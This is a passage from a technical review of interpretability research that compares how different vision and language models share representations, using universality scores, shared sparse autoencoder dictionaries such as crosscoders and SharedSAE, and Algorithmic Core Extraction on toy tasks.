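The result does not show that ten dimensions are enough for the network's own task, because Chen and Bonner compared the reduced activations with brain data but did not test whether the networks could still classify images with them. The universality score does not depend on the network's output either. A property that every network encodes and none uses, like the length of the input in the earlier example, would score close to 1. A dimension that separates two similar breeds of dog might score near 0 and still determine some of the network's answers.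 The ten dimensions are a core in the first section's sense of directions that recur, but showing that they are sufficient would require ablation.

Even as a claim about the brain, the result depends on the similarity measure. Dimensions with high variance dominate the differences between photographs, so removing hundreds of weak dimensions changes the similarity score very little. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the cortex encodes natural scenes along very many dimensions, whose variance follows a power law over almost four orders of magnitude. According to the study, methods limited to the highest-variance dimensions miss most of the information about the image. Ten dimensions can therefore reproduce a similarity score without containing most of what a network and a brain have in common.

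Scoring principal components can also miss a shared core. In model B of the worked example, s and v have equal variance, so the choice of components is arbitrary, and they may be the original neurons, each of which mixes s with v. In that case neither component scores near 1, even though the models share s perfectly. Scoring a network's own axes works only if those axes already separate shared content from the rest, which the shared response model does not assume. Chen and Bonner suggest aligning many networks along common axes as a next step.

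### Non-negative dimensions in 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, avoided the activation axes altogether. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, to 162 vision models and recorded the last layer before the output. For each model they built a matrix K of similarities between photographs, where zᵢ is the model's activation for photograph i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance:

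Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

They then looked for a matrix H with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

K ≈ HHᵀ.

Each column of H is a dimension. It gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and the photographs with the highest weights show what the dimension represents. Since all the models saw the same photographs, one can compare columns from different models directly, without an alignment map. If H could have negative entries, one could replace it with HR for any rotation R and get the same product. Most rotations would make some entries negative, so in practice the ban on negative entries leaves little freedom beyond the order of the columns.

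To estimate how strongly each dimension recurs across models, Mahner and colleagues first matched the 50 dimensions of each pair of models one-to-one, choosing the matching with the highest total squared cosine similarity. They then corrected for chance, because two lists of non-negative numbers always look somewhat similar. They shuffled the photographs 1,000 times, took the 95th percentile of the resulting similarities as a threshold a, and rescaled each similarity c to (c − a)/(1 − a), setting negative values to zero. A dimension's universality score is its average corrected similarity across the 161 other models.

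Universality scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. The factorization itself limits how high they can go, since repeated runs on the same model had an agreement of only 0.84 for the typical dimension. The most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling, so the models converge only in part, and no dimension came close to recurring exactly in all of them.

### Why shared dimensions were easier to interpret

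Mahner and colleagues showed 432 people the top photographs for 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, people saw a shared concept, alone or together with a visual property.

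The likely reason is that universal dimensions follow object categories, which people already have names for. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in weights was between categories. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was within categories, for example between photographs of the same kind of object from different angles. Many of the models also learned from images that people had sorted into categories, so their agreement on categories is not surprising. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours models built for tasks that people find useful.

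Some of the uninterpretable dimensions may also be artifacts of the method. Agreement between repeated runs on one model was as low as 0.23 for some dimensions. A dimension that does not reappear in a second run on the same model is unlikely to appear in other models, and it may have no clear meaning. It would count as model-specific even if it reflected the factorization more than the model.

Interpretable dimensions were not more important to the models, at least by one measure. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the similarity matrix. The loss had almost no correlation with the dimension's universality (0.01). Keeping only the recurring dimensions therefore makes a model easier to interpret but discards a good deal of its structure.

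### Accuracy, size and training

Mahner and colleagues found no reliable evidence that better models have more in common. They averaged the scores within each model and compared these averages with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Over the 101 models with known accuracy, the ordinary correlation was 0.19 (p = 0.052), just short of the usual threshold for significance. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was −0.04, so a few unusual models probably account for the 0.19. The correlation between average score and number of parameters was 0.08 (p = 0.31) over all 162 models.

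This appears to conflict with the observation that larger and better vision models have more Rosetta neurons, but a larger model has more neurons that could have a match, whereas Mahner and colleagues averaged over 50 dimensions for every model. The near-zero correlation with accuracy also fits poorly with their suggestion that universality emerges from successful visual learning, unless success means something other than accuracy on ImageNet. However, they found that models with higher universality better predicted both neural activity in the visual cortex of two macaques (r = 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out (r = 0.76).

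They also compared models that differed mainly in one respect. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same data, and neither did training on a larger version of ImageNet. Among ten self-supervised models, which learn without human labels, those trained by contrasting images scored much higher than the rest, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.065). With so few models, this is weak evidence that the training objective doesn't matter. The task mattered a great deal among networks with the same architecture and images. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simple two-dimensional tasks had the fewest.

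### Choosing a threshold, models and inputs

Both studies of vision models found a continuous range of scores, so the size of the core depends on the chosen cutoff. Chen and Bonner kept the top ten or five dimensions. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions at the median for their tests on brain activity and human judgments, so half of them are "universal" by construction. Neither rule estimates how many dimensions the models share. A more defensible threshold would be well above the score for shuffled inputs and would account for how closely repeated runs on one model agree.

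The method of combining scores across models matters as much as the threshold. If 11 of 19 other networks predict a dimension perfectly and the remaining eight cannot predict it at all, its median score is 1 but its mean is 0.58. The median is therefore suitable for finding what most models share. If the core should contain only what every model has, the lowest score is the better measure, although a single defective model can then remove every dimension from the core.

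A score can also be interpreted only relative to the set of models used to compute it. Chen and Bonner point out that if a group of networks were trained to count red pixels, the count would be universal within that group. Networks that differ only in their seeds will share whatever their common architecture and training data impose, so a core that also recurs across architectures and tasks is stronger evidence of something general. Near-duplicate models can also inflate scores. When Mahner and colleagues rescored each model using only models from other architecture families, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the old ones. Random subsets of 32 models gave almost the same ranking as all 162 (0.97). These figures are for each model's average score, and the scores of individual dimensions could be less stable.

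The inputs determine which dimensions can appear. A feature that hardly varies over the chosen inputs contributes almost nothing to the similarities between them, even if it is important elsewhere. When Mahner and colleagues replaced their photographs of single objects with cluttered scenes, the ranking of models largely held (0.81), but both sets consist of photographs of everyday objects. Chen and Bonner leave open whether their dimensions would recur for drawings. Someone looking for the core of a particular task should choose inputs on which that task's variables change, and hold some of those inputs out to test the selected dimensions.

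## Training one dictionary of features for several models

A layer can have no more principal components than it has dimensions, which is too few for a network in superposition. The larger dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit. To find the dictionary entries that several models share, one can train an SAE for each model and match the latents afterwards, or train a single dictionary for all the models at once.

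### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched SAE latents after training. They ran two language models on the same text and paired each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in the other's whose activations correlated most strongly with it across tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five most strongly activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents were matched to the same one. In most comparisons, 10–30% of the pairs remained, typically about 20%. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% remained.

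They also tested whether the surviving latents are arranged alike in the two models. They compared the latents' dictionary directions using SVCCA, a version of CCA that first drops low-variance directions. A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, so a linear map can align much of the two arrangements. The distances between latents, a stricter measure, correlated only weakly across the two models (0.195), although random pairings gave almost zero. Both scores describe only the latents that survived the filters.

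The models may share more than a fifth of their features, despite the low survival rate. The filters remove punctuation latents even if both models have them, and one SAE may split a feature that the other keeps whole. SAEs also differ between training runs on the same model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) measured this effect. The median best correlation was 0.45 between SAEs of different models, and only 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. A good part of the mismatch between models therefore comes from the SAEs.

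Lan and colleagues' post-hoc matching procedure compares activations token by token, so it works only for models with the same tokenizer.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns the matching during training. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for layers of one model and then applied it to several models. If hₘ is model m's activation for some input, the crosscoder computes one set of latent strengths f for all models and reconstructs each model from it:

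f = ReLU(Σₘ Eₘhₘ + b), ĥₘ = Dₘf + cₘ.

Each model has its own encoder Eₘ and decoder Dₘ. Column i of Dₘ, written dₘᵢ, is the direction of latent i in model m. The same latent can therefore point in different directions in different models, and what makes it the same latent is that it is active on the same inputs. Training minimizes

Σₘ ‖hₘ − ĥₘ‖² + Σₘ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dₘᵢ‖.

The second term keeps most latents inactive. It also lets a latent belong to only one model, since a direction of length zero in the other model adds nothing to the term. The relative lengths of a latent's directions thus show which models use it.

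Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative lengths fell into three clear groups: base only, fine-tuned only and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, so about 99% were shared, and nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models. This is an easy case, however, because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of one model during training, which are similarly closely related.

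Results for models of different sizes are less clear. In a preliminary experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models. The early layers of all three tended to share latents, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the larger two. Lan and colleagues instead found the highest similarity in the middle layers, possibly because they scored only latents that already had a good match, whereas the crosscoder result covers all latents.

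Latents that belong to only one model are harder to study than shared ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since altered crosscoders to find these latents more reliably. A crosscoder is also awkward to use on a single model, because its encoder adds up contributions from all the models it was trained on.

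### One encoder at a time, or a joint vote

Once trained, a universal SAE can compute the shared latents from one model's activations without running the others. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) pick one model at random at each training step, encode its activations, and use the resulting latent strengths to reconstruct the activations of all the models. This trains each model's encoder to work without the others. They trained 6,144 latents on the final layers of three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images.

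The entropy −Σ pₘ log pₘ / log 3 measures how evenly a latent's activations are spread across the three models, where pₘ is the share that occur in model m. It equals 1 if the latent activates equally often in all three, and about 0.63 if it activates equally often in two and never in the third. The observed values had peaks near 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 latents at the upper peak. A latent can activate equally often in all three models but on different images. On average, only 27–34% of a latent's activations in one model coincided with activations in both others.

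Thasarathan and colleagues also matched the shared dictionary to SAEs trained on each model separately. Depending on the model, 23–38% of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. However, two SAEs trained separately on the same model would also match imperfectly, and without that baseline one cannot tell how many of the concepts are new. Their other main finding is that latents active in all models at once matter most for reconstruction (r = 0.63). This correlation partly follows from how they measure importance. The measure uses a latent's average strength, and both that average and the number of times the latent is active in all models together rise with how often it is active.

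*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces all models to activate the same latents for the same input, which a Universal SAE does not do. Each model's encoder gives every latent a score. SPARC adds each latent's scores across models, picks the k latents with the highest totals, and sets all other latents to zero in every model. Each model keeps its own strengths for the chosen latents. A second term in the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing one model's activation from another model's latent strengths.

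The SPARC paper tested the method on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For each latent and encoder, it collected the labels of the 50 test images that activated the latent most, then measured how much these labels overlapped between encoders on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
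| Joint | yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | no | 0.73 |
| Separate for each encoder | yes | 0.26 |
| Separate for each encoder | no | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | yes | 0.22 |

Joint selection accounts for most of the gain. But it also restricts each latent to images that the encoders jointly selected for it, which raises the overlap whether or not the encoders agree. SharedSAE addresses the separate question of whether the models would select the same latents independently.

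### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on four base language models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They read the residual stream about 85% of the way through each network. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. They trained it on about four million matched positions from educational web pages.

They first match positions with the window procedure described earlier and take each model's activation at the last token of its window. In 93% of the matches, the window is just one token long in each model. The few failures are mostly long digit strings and phrases in scripts such as Khmer. Over 91% of each model's tokens become matched positions.

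Each model then has its own encoder, which turns the activation xₘ into strengths for all 32,768 latents:

aₘ = ReLU(zₘ), zₘ = Eₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + b.

Next comes the choice of latents. In half of the training steps, all the models vote. The procedure divides each model's strengths by their overall length, adds them up,

Σₘ aₘ/‖aₘ‖,

and takes the 128 largest entries (joint selection). In the other half, a randomly chosen model's 128 strongest latents serve for all four models. This prepares the encoders for solo selection, in which one model runs alone and uses its own 128 strongest latents. That is how someone would normally use the finished dictionary.

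The normalization affects only the vote. Each model keeps its original strengths for the selected latents, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct its own activation. For cross-reconstruction from model m to model n, the strengths of m are first multiplied by ‖zₙ‖/‖zₘ‖, to bring them to n's scale, and then go through n's decoder. With the error of a reconstruction x̂ defined as ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², the loss is

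L = (average self-reconstruction error) + λ(average cross-reconstruction error) + L_aux/32.

The weight λ is 1, and L_aux is a standard term that brings unused latents back into play.

### What each part is for

Ognev and colleagues changed one part at a time in a smaller version of the experiment, with 800,000 positions and 256 active latents.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Votes not normalized | Gemma's share of the vote rose from about 25% to 93% |
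| No training steps with solo selection | Gemma's FVE under solo selection fell from 0.73 to 0.16 |
| No rescaling between models | Cross-reconstruction FVE fell from 0.60 to −42 |
| No cross-reconstruction loss | Cross-reconstruction FVE fell from 0.60 to 0.04, and the correlation of latent strengths between models from 0.87 to 0.70 |

The models' votes need to be normalized because the typical length of their activations differs by up to three orders of magnitude. Without normalization, Gemma's FVE stayed at 96% of what a dedicated SAE achieves, while that of the other three models dropped to 90–92%. The training loss barely changed, so someone watching only the loss would miss the problem.

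Removing the cross-reconstruction loss hardly affected each model's self-reconstruction. Good self-reconstruction is therefore no evidence of shared content, as with the Universal Activation Bus, because the same latent index can represent different things in different models.

### Reconstruction compared with dedicated SAEs

For the main comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained every system on the full data until it stopped improving. They measured FVE and also next-token prediction after replacing the model's activation with its reconstruction. Recovered cross-entropy is 1 if the prediction loss stays the same and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average activation. For KL divergence, lower is better. All figures except those in the last column are averages over the four models.

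| System | FVE | Recovered cross-entropy | KL divergence | FVE on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAE per model | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.274 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE, solo selection | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.330 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.515 | 0.787 |
| SPARC, solo selection | 0.613 | 0.770 | 1.534 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.233 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the dedicated SAEs' FVE, but its KL divergence is a fifth higher on average and two thirds higher for Qwen (0.309 versus 0.186). Recovered cross-entropy obscures this increase because a score of 0 means replacing the activation with its average, which is so damaging that most reasonable reconstructions score close to 1.

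SPARC and the crosscoder score poorly mainly because of their results on Gemma. On the other three models, SPARC's FVE is 0.73–0.75 and the crosscoder's is 0.68–0.69. Neither was designed for solo use, and Universal SAEs and SPARC come from work on images. Ognev and colleagues ran SPARC's released code but had to rebuild the Universal SAE from its published description. The ranking is therefore good evidence about solo use on these four models, but not about how well the older methods work in general.

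Latent strengths from one model also reconstruct the others well, with an average FVE of 0.749 under joint selection. This figure is somewhat inflated because the rescaling uses the length of the target model's own encoding for each token. In a stricter test, the target model ran on reconstructions made with solo selection and a fixed scale for each pair of models. These recovered 94% of the cross-entropy on average, compared with 95–97% for the target's own latents, though the KL divergence roughly doubled.

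Ognev and colleagues included Gemma, although Kim and colleagues had dropped a larger Gemma-3 model from the Universal Activation Bus when it failed to align. The two studies used different layers and model sizes. Ognev and colleagues also checked that their chosen layers had no extremely large activations, which can dominate a fit based on variance.

### How to tell whether models share a latent

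Ognev and colleagues used several measures, and each can miss something that another detects.

The effective number of models counts how evenly the models use a latent. If model m selects it nₘ times, the number is

(Σ nₘ)² / Σ nₘ².

The measure is 4 when four models each select a latent 100 times, 2 when only two do, and 1 when only one does. SharedSAE scored about 3.9, but shuffling the latents among others of similar frequency already gave more than 3.4, so the score is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks. The measure also does not show whether the models select the latent on the same tokens.

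One can test whether the models share features by counting the latents they all select on the same token. On an average token, all four models independently selected 59 of the same latents out of 128, compared with about 3 by chance. One can also take a single latent, list the 50 positions where it is strongest in each model, and count how many of those positions two models share.

The third measure is the correlation between a latent's strengths in two models across all positions, including those where the latent is zero in one model. It shows how closely the models match in where a feature is present and how strongly.

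These measures depend heavily on whether latents are selected jointly or solo. Suppose a latent's strengths in two models are unrelated when it is active, with a standard deviation half as large as the mean. If joint selection makes the latent active at the same 1% of positions in both models, the correlation is still about 0.8, because both strengths are zero at the other 99%. Under solo selection, the correlation is lower if the latent is active at different positions in the two models. The table gives medians over latents.

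| System | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, solo selection | Shared top positions out of 50, solo selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 | 31.5 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Universal SAE | not applicable | 0.00 | 28 |
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 | 13.5 |

SPARC appears to have the best-aligned dictionary under joint selection, but its median correlation is zero under solo selection. Its models still agreed on 49 of 128 latents for an average token. When selecting alone, Gemma used only about 7,700 of SPARC's latents, while OLMo used 31,000. On the latents Gemma used, its correlations with the other models were 0.74–0.77. The other pairs' medians also include thousands of rarely active latents on which the models don't agree. SPARC therefore has a shared core covering about a quarter of its dictionary, and joint selection kept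 the rest out of the measurement. The Universal SAE's agreement is also concentrated in its frequently active latents.

Even with solo selection, the test partly depends on training, because SharedSAE's loss rewards agreement between models. Ognev and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train the dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72, so most of the agreement holds on new text.

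### Whether descriptions and effects transfer

The practical aim is to describe a latent once and reuse the description for every model. Ognev and colleagues had a language model write descriptions for 100 latents and automatically scored their clarity in each of four models. Only 17% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9 in any model. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models, though the average includes the models in which they reached 0.9. For dedicated SAEs, only 4–10% of descriptions were that clear in their own model, so automatic descriptions seem to be a bottleneck with or without sharing.

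In a second test, they wrote a separate description of each latent for each model and compared the four descriptions only afterwards. For 88 of 90 latents, all four described the same concept. They had picked these latents partly for their high correlation between models, so the result applies to the best-aligned part of the dictionary.

A latent can have the same meaning in two models but different effects, and the evidence for shared effects is weaker than the evidence for shared meanings. To test for shared effects, researchers added a latent's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The lists for two models typically overlapped by 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The true agreement may be higher, because a latent sometimes promoted English words in one model and their Chinese equivalents in another. They also tried using 12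 latents to steer all four models towards a concept. Latents for topics such as geological strata often worked, but latents that detect particular tokens, such as month names, never did.

### How much the agreed latents reconstruct alone

The latents that all four models select independently for a token, which Ognev and colleagues call consensus latents, are the closest thing here to a shared core. The team reconstructed each model's activations from these latents alone and compared the FVE with that of three other sets of latents.

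| Latents kept | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Consensus only (59 on average) | 0.736 | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Same number, model's own strongest | 0.758 | 0.740 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| Those outside the consensus | −1.139 | −0.010 | 0.032 | −8.247 | −2.341 |

Fewer than half of the active latents therefore account for 90% of the FVE. The third row is the important control, since any set that includes the strongest latents would do well. The consensus latents do almost as well as the model's own strongest latents, so the latents the models agree on are close to the most important ones for each activation. The remaining latents may still be useful despite the negative values in the last row. The decoder learned their directions for use with the others, and without those the sum can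 end up far from the real activation.

This core changes from token to token, so it is not a fixed subspace that one could isolate once and study. FVE measures variance, so it does not show whether the models could still predict text from the consensus latents alone.

One can also define a core for the whole dictionary. Using solo selection and a threshold of 0.1% of tokens, Ognev and colleagues counted 10,776 latents used by all four models, 1,650 used by two or three, and 1,144 used by one. The other 19,190 were too rare to classify. Many latents appeared model-specific only because the data were limited. Of 1,397 that seemed specific in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 305 still did with 100,000. The researchers also examined the encoders' responses before any selection for the 66 most doubtful latents. Of these, 24 responded in only one model, which was Gemma in 21 cases.

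SharedSAE is well suited to finding what models share, but it can't be used to estimate how much they don't share. Its loss favours latents that help reconstruct all four models, and only 128 latents can be active per token. A feature that exists in only one model therefore has little chance of getting a latent and is likely to end up in the reconstruction error. The models may have more features of their own than SharedSAE's results suggest.

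### Attaching a new model

After training the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues can add a model without changing the existing latents or their descriptions. They freeze the original models' encoders and decoders and run those models on matched text. The original models' joint vote selects the latents for half of the training steps, and the new model selects its own for the other half. Training updates only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases.

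For each of the four models, they trained a dictionary on the other three and then attached the one left out. Under solo selection, the attached models reached about 98% of the FVE of their dedicated SAEs. Their latent strengths correlated with those of the original models at a median of 0.785, the same as when all four trained together. This is better evidence of a shared core than the earlier correlations, because the left-out model had no influence on what the latents mean. However, its encoder learned from the other models' choices, so the result shows that the same features can be read from the left-out model's activations, but not that the model uses them in the same way.

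The method also worked for models outside the original four. Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention, reached 97% of its dedicated SAE's FVE. Without training steps in which it alone selected the latents, its FVE was 0.35 instead of 0.78. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and the unrelated Hunyuan-1.8B reached 1.006 and 1.010 times the FVE of their dedicated SAEs. A dedicated SAE of the same size could in principle learn the same encoder and decoder, so ratios above 1 mean the dedicated SAEs had not reached their best possible fit.

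Simpler ways of attaching a model did worse. Ognev and colleagues linearly mapped the new model's activations to Qwen3's, then applied Qwen3's existing encoder. For the left-out Gemma model, this gave 69% of the dedicated SAE's FVE, compared with 98% for a newly trained encoder and decoder. Training only a new decoder gave 80%. A linear map can be used to look up a description with little compute, but the new model needs its own encoder for the latents to account for most of its activations.

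All of these models have about one to two billion parameters, and the text was English. A smaller run at half depth reached 92–96% of the dedicated SAEs' FVE under solo selection, so the result doesn't depend on using activations from near the networks' output.

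## Isolating the subspace that a task depends on

Recurring dimensions and shared dictionaries show what several models represent, but a network can represent something without using it. Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), instead searches each network separately for the directions that a task depends on, tests them by ablation, and then compares networks.

### The steps of the method

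ACE looks for directions that meet two conditions. The activations must vary along the direction from one input to the next, and changing the activation along it must change the output. These conditions are rough counterparts of controllability and observability in Kalman's theory. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a set of N inputs and a score f that captures the task. The score can be the network's logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next token) or a difference between some of them.
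2. Store the layer's activations on these inputs in a matrix H, with one row per input, and subtract the mean of each column.
3. For each input, compute the Jacobian of f, which lists how fast each output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. Stack the Jacobians into a second matrix, J.
4. Take the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ.
5. Keep the first r columns of U, written Uᵣ, and map them back into activation space. The core is the subspace spanned by the columns of HᵀUᵣ. If Q is an orthonormal basis for it, then P = QQᵀ projects activations onto the core.
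6. Ablate. Replacing h with Ph keeps only the core, and replacing h with h − Ph removes it.
7. Fit a linear operator to the core coordinates z = Qᵀh, to describe how the core's state changes from one step of the task to the next.

Each entry of HJᵀ is the dot product of one input's mean-centered activation and another input's gradient. It estimates how much the second input's output would change if the first input's centered activation were added to the second's activation. A direction contributes nothing to these entries if activations don't vary along it or if changes along it don't affect the output.

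The singular values show how much each direction contributes, and a sharp drop suggests how many to keep. ACE ranks the directions using only activations and gradients, so the ablation in step 6 is a test that the core can fail. But in two of his four experiments, Schiffman also used ablation to choose r. For those, the fairer test is on inputs that weren't used to choose r.

### The two-model example by hand

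In the earlier example, models A and B both output s, but A also carries an unused quantity u and B carries an unused quantity v. Suppose s has a variance of 1, u and v each have a variance of 9, and all three are uncorrelated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (s, u) | ((s+v)/√2, (s−v)/√2) |
| Variance of each coordinate | 1 and 9 | 5 and 5 |
| Covariance of the two coordinates | 0 | −4 |
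| First principal component | (0, 1), carrying u | (1, −1)/√2, carrying v |
| Jacobian of the output | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| Direction found by ACE | (1, 0), carrying s | (1, 1)/√2, carrying s |

Principal component analysis picks the direction with the most variance, so it returns u in A and v in B. Neither affects the output.

ACE gives a different answer. In A, the Jacobian is (1, 0) for every input, so every column of HJᵀ lists the values of s. HJᵀ therefore has only one nonzero singular value, and the first column of U is proportional to that list. Multiplying this column by Hᵀ gives the covariance of each coordinate with s, up to a constant, and these covariances are (1, 0). In B, multiplying the hidden state by the Jacobian also gives s. Each coordinate has a covariance of 1/√2 with s, so the result is (1, 1)/√2.

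When the output is linear, ACE returns the direction that covaries with the output, which may differ from the direction the output depends on. The two are the same here only because s is uncorrelated with u and v. If s and u had a correlation of 0.5 in model A, their covariance would be 1.5, and ACE would return a direction proportional to (1, 1.5), with more weight on u than on s. Removing that direction would still leave an output uncorrelated with s, but keeping only that direction would give an output whose correlation with s is about 0.64. The core would therefore pass the removal test but do poorly when kept on its own. To avoid this, the inputs should vary the task's own variable independently of everything else.

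Two familiar methods are special cases of ACE. If the output is equally sensitive to every direction, ACE gives the principal components. If the task has two classes and a linear readout fitted by least squares, ACE gives the difference between the classes' mean activations, which researchers often use as a steering vector.

### Three dimensions for a Markov chain

Schiffman's first test used the transformers from the start of the first section, which predict the next symbol from a four-state process. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and moves to the next state in a cycle with probability 0.25. Each network has one layer and 64-dimensional activations. Schiffman kept enough directions to account for 99.9% of the total strength measured by the singular values, which gave a three-dimensional core in each network.

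Keeping only the core left accuracy at 0.748 in all three networks, the same as the full networks. Removing it lowered accuracy to 0.24–0.26, about what guessing among four symbols would give. A three-dimensional core makes sense for this task because the probabilities of the four states sum to one, so three of them determine the fourth.

The cores lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces of activation space, with principal angles of 76–89 degrees between them. Their overlap was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 3/64, or about 0.05, for two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space. Yet their content is nearly the same, since their coordinates had correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93–0.96 after alignment by CCA.

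Schiffman also fitted an operator A that predicts each core state from the previous one, z(t+1) ≈ Az(t). Its eigenvalues describe how the state evolves and don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

The four-state process has the eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50, besides the eigenvalue of 1 that every such process has. The operators of all three cores reproduced the complex pair to two decimal places, and their remaining eigenvalues were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48.

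The matching eigenvalues show that the core encodes the state of the process, but the ablations are needed to show that the network uses this information for its predictions. The state is the current symbol, so any three coordinates that encode it linearly will follow the process on average, and a regression on them will return the eigenvalues of the process.

Principal component analysis finds the same three directions here, but it is a poor guide to how many to keep. It takes 43–46 principal components to capture 99.9% of the activations' variance, while three or four ACE directions capture 99.9% of ACE's own measure. When the networks' full activations are aligned by CCA, the three most correlated directions are neither sufficient nor necessary, which is direct evidence that the directions networks share most closely need not be the ones their task depends on. Schiffman also ran controls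 with random subspaces and untrained networks.

### Modular addition and core inflation

The second task is addition modulo 53, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 52. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on half of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. Networks trained this way often show grokking, in which they first memorize the training pairs and only much later answer new pairs correctly. All three had reached perfect accuracy on the other half by epoch 800, or 800 passes through the training data.

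Networks can solve modular addition by treating numbers as angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that represents a number a by the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)) on a circle, where p is the modulus and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Each frequency needs two dimensions, and for p = 53 there are 26 distinct frequencies.

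The core that ACE extracted was neither sufficient nor necessary before grokking, but at grokking a core appeared that was both. Schiffman averaged the core activations for each answer and fitted an operator that maps the average for answer c to the average for c + 1. Many of the operator's eigenvalues lay close to the unit circle, at angles that are multiples of 2π/53, so adding one to the answer rotates the core's state at several frequencies, as the angle method requires.

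The core then grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, although accuracy was already perfect. Schiffman calls this core inflation. To find the cause, he copied the networks at epoch 900 and continued training with and without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The core grew only with weight decay. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, stayed on in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

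### Why small weights favour many frequencies

One might expect shrinking weights to make a network simpler. To see why the core can grow instead, let αₖ be the strength with which the network uses frequency k. If the right answer is c, a candidate answer c′ gets the score

Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(c − c′)/p).

The right answer's lead over the next number is therefore

m = Σₖ αₖ(1 − cos(2πk/p)).

Once the network has memorized its training data, it only has to keep this lead large enough, and weight decay pushes it to do so with the smallest penalty, which Schiffman measures by the sum of the squared strengths. For a given lead, the sum is smallest when each αₖ is proportional to its factor 1 − cos(2πk/p), so every frequency contributes. If all the factors were 1, for example, producing a lead of 10 with one frequency would give a penalty of 10² = 100, while spreading it over 25 frequencies at a strength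 of 0.4 each would reduce the penalty to 25 × 0.4² = 4.

This argument is weakened by the fact that weight decay penalizes the weights, not the strengths. If each strength is the product of two weights, the smallest penalty for a strength α is 2|α|, so the smallest penalty for a lead of 10 is 20, however many frequencies contribute to it.

The extra frequencies repeat the same computation, but they also increase the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong one. For any single frequency, some wrong answer lies right next to the correct one on the circle. With p = 53 and a strength of 1, the lead over that answer is only 1 − cos(2π/53), or about 0.007. Dividing the same total strength equally among all 26 frequencies gives a lead of about 1.02 over every wrong answer, because an answer that is close at one frequency is far away at others. Zhong and colleagues found a related effect in a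 one-layer network trained with p = 59. The network was right on 32.8% of inputs with only one of its circles and on 91.4% with three.

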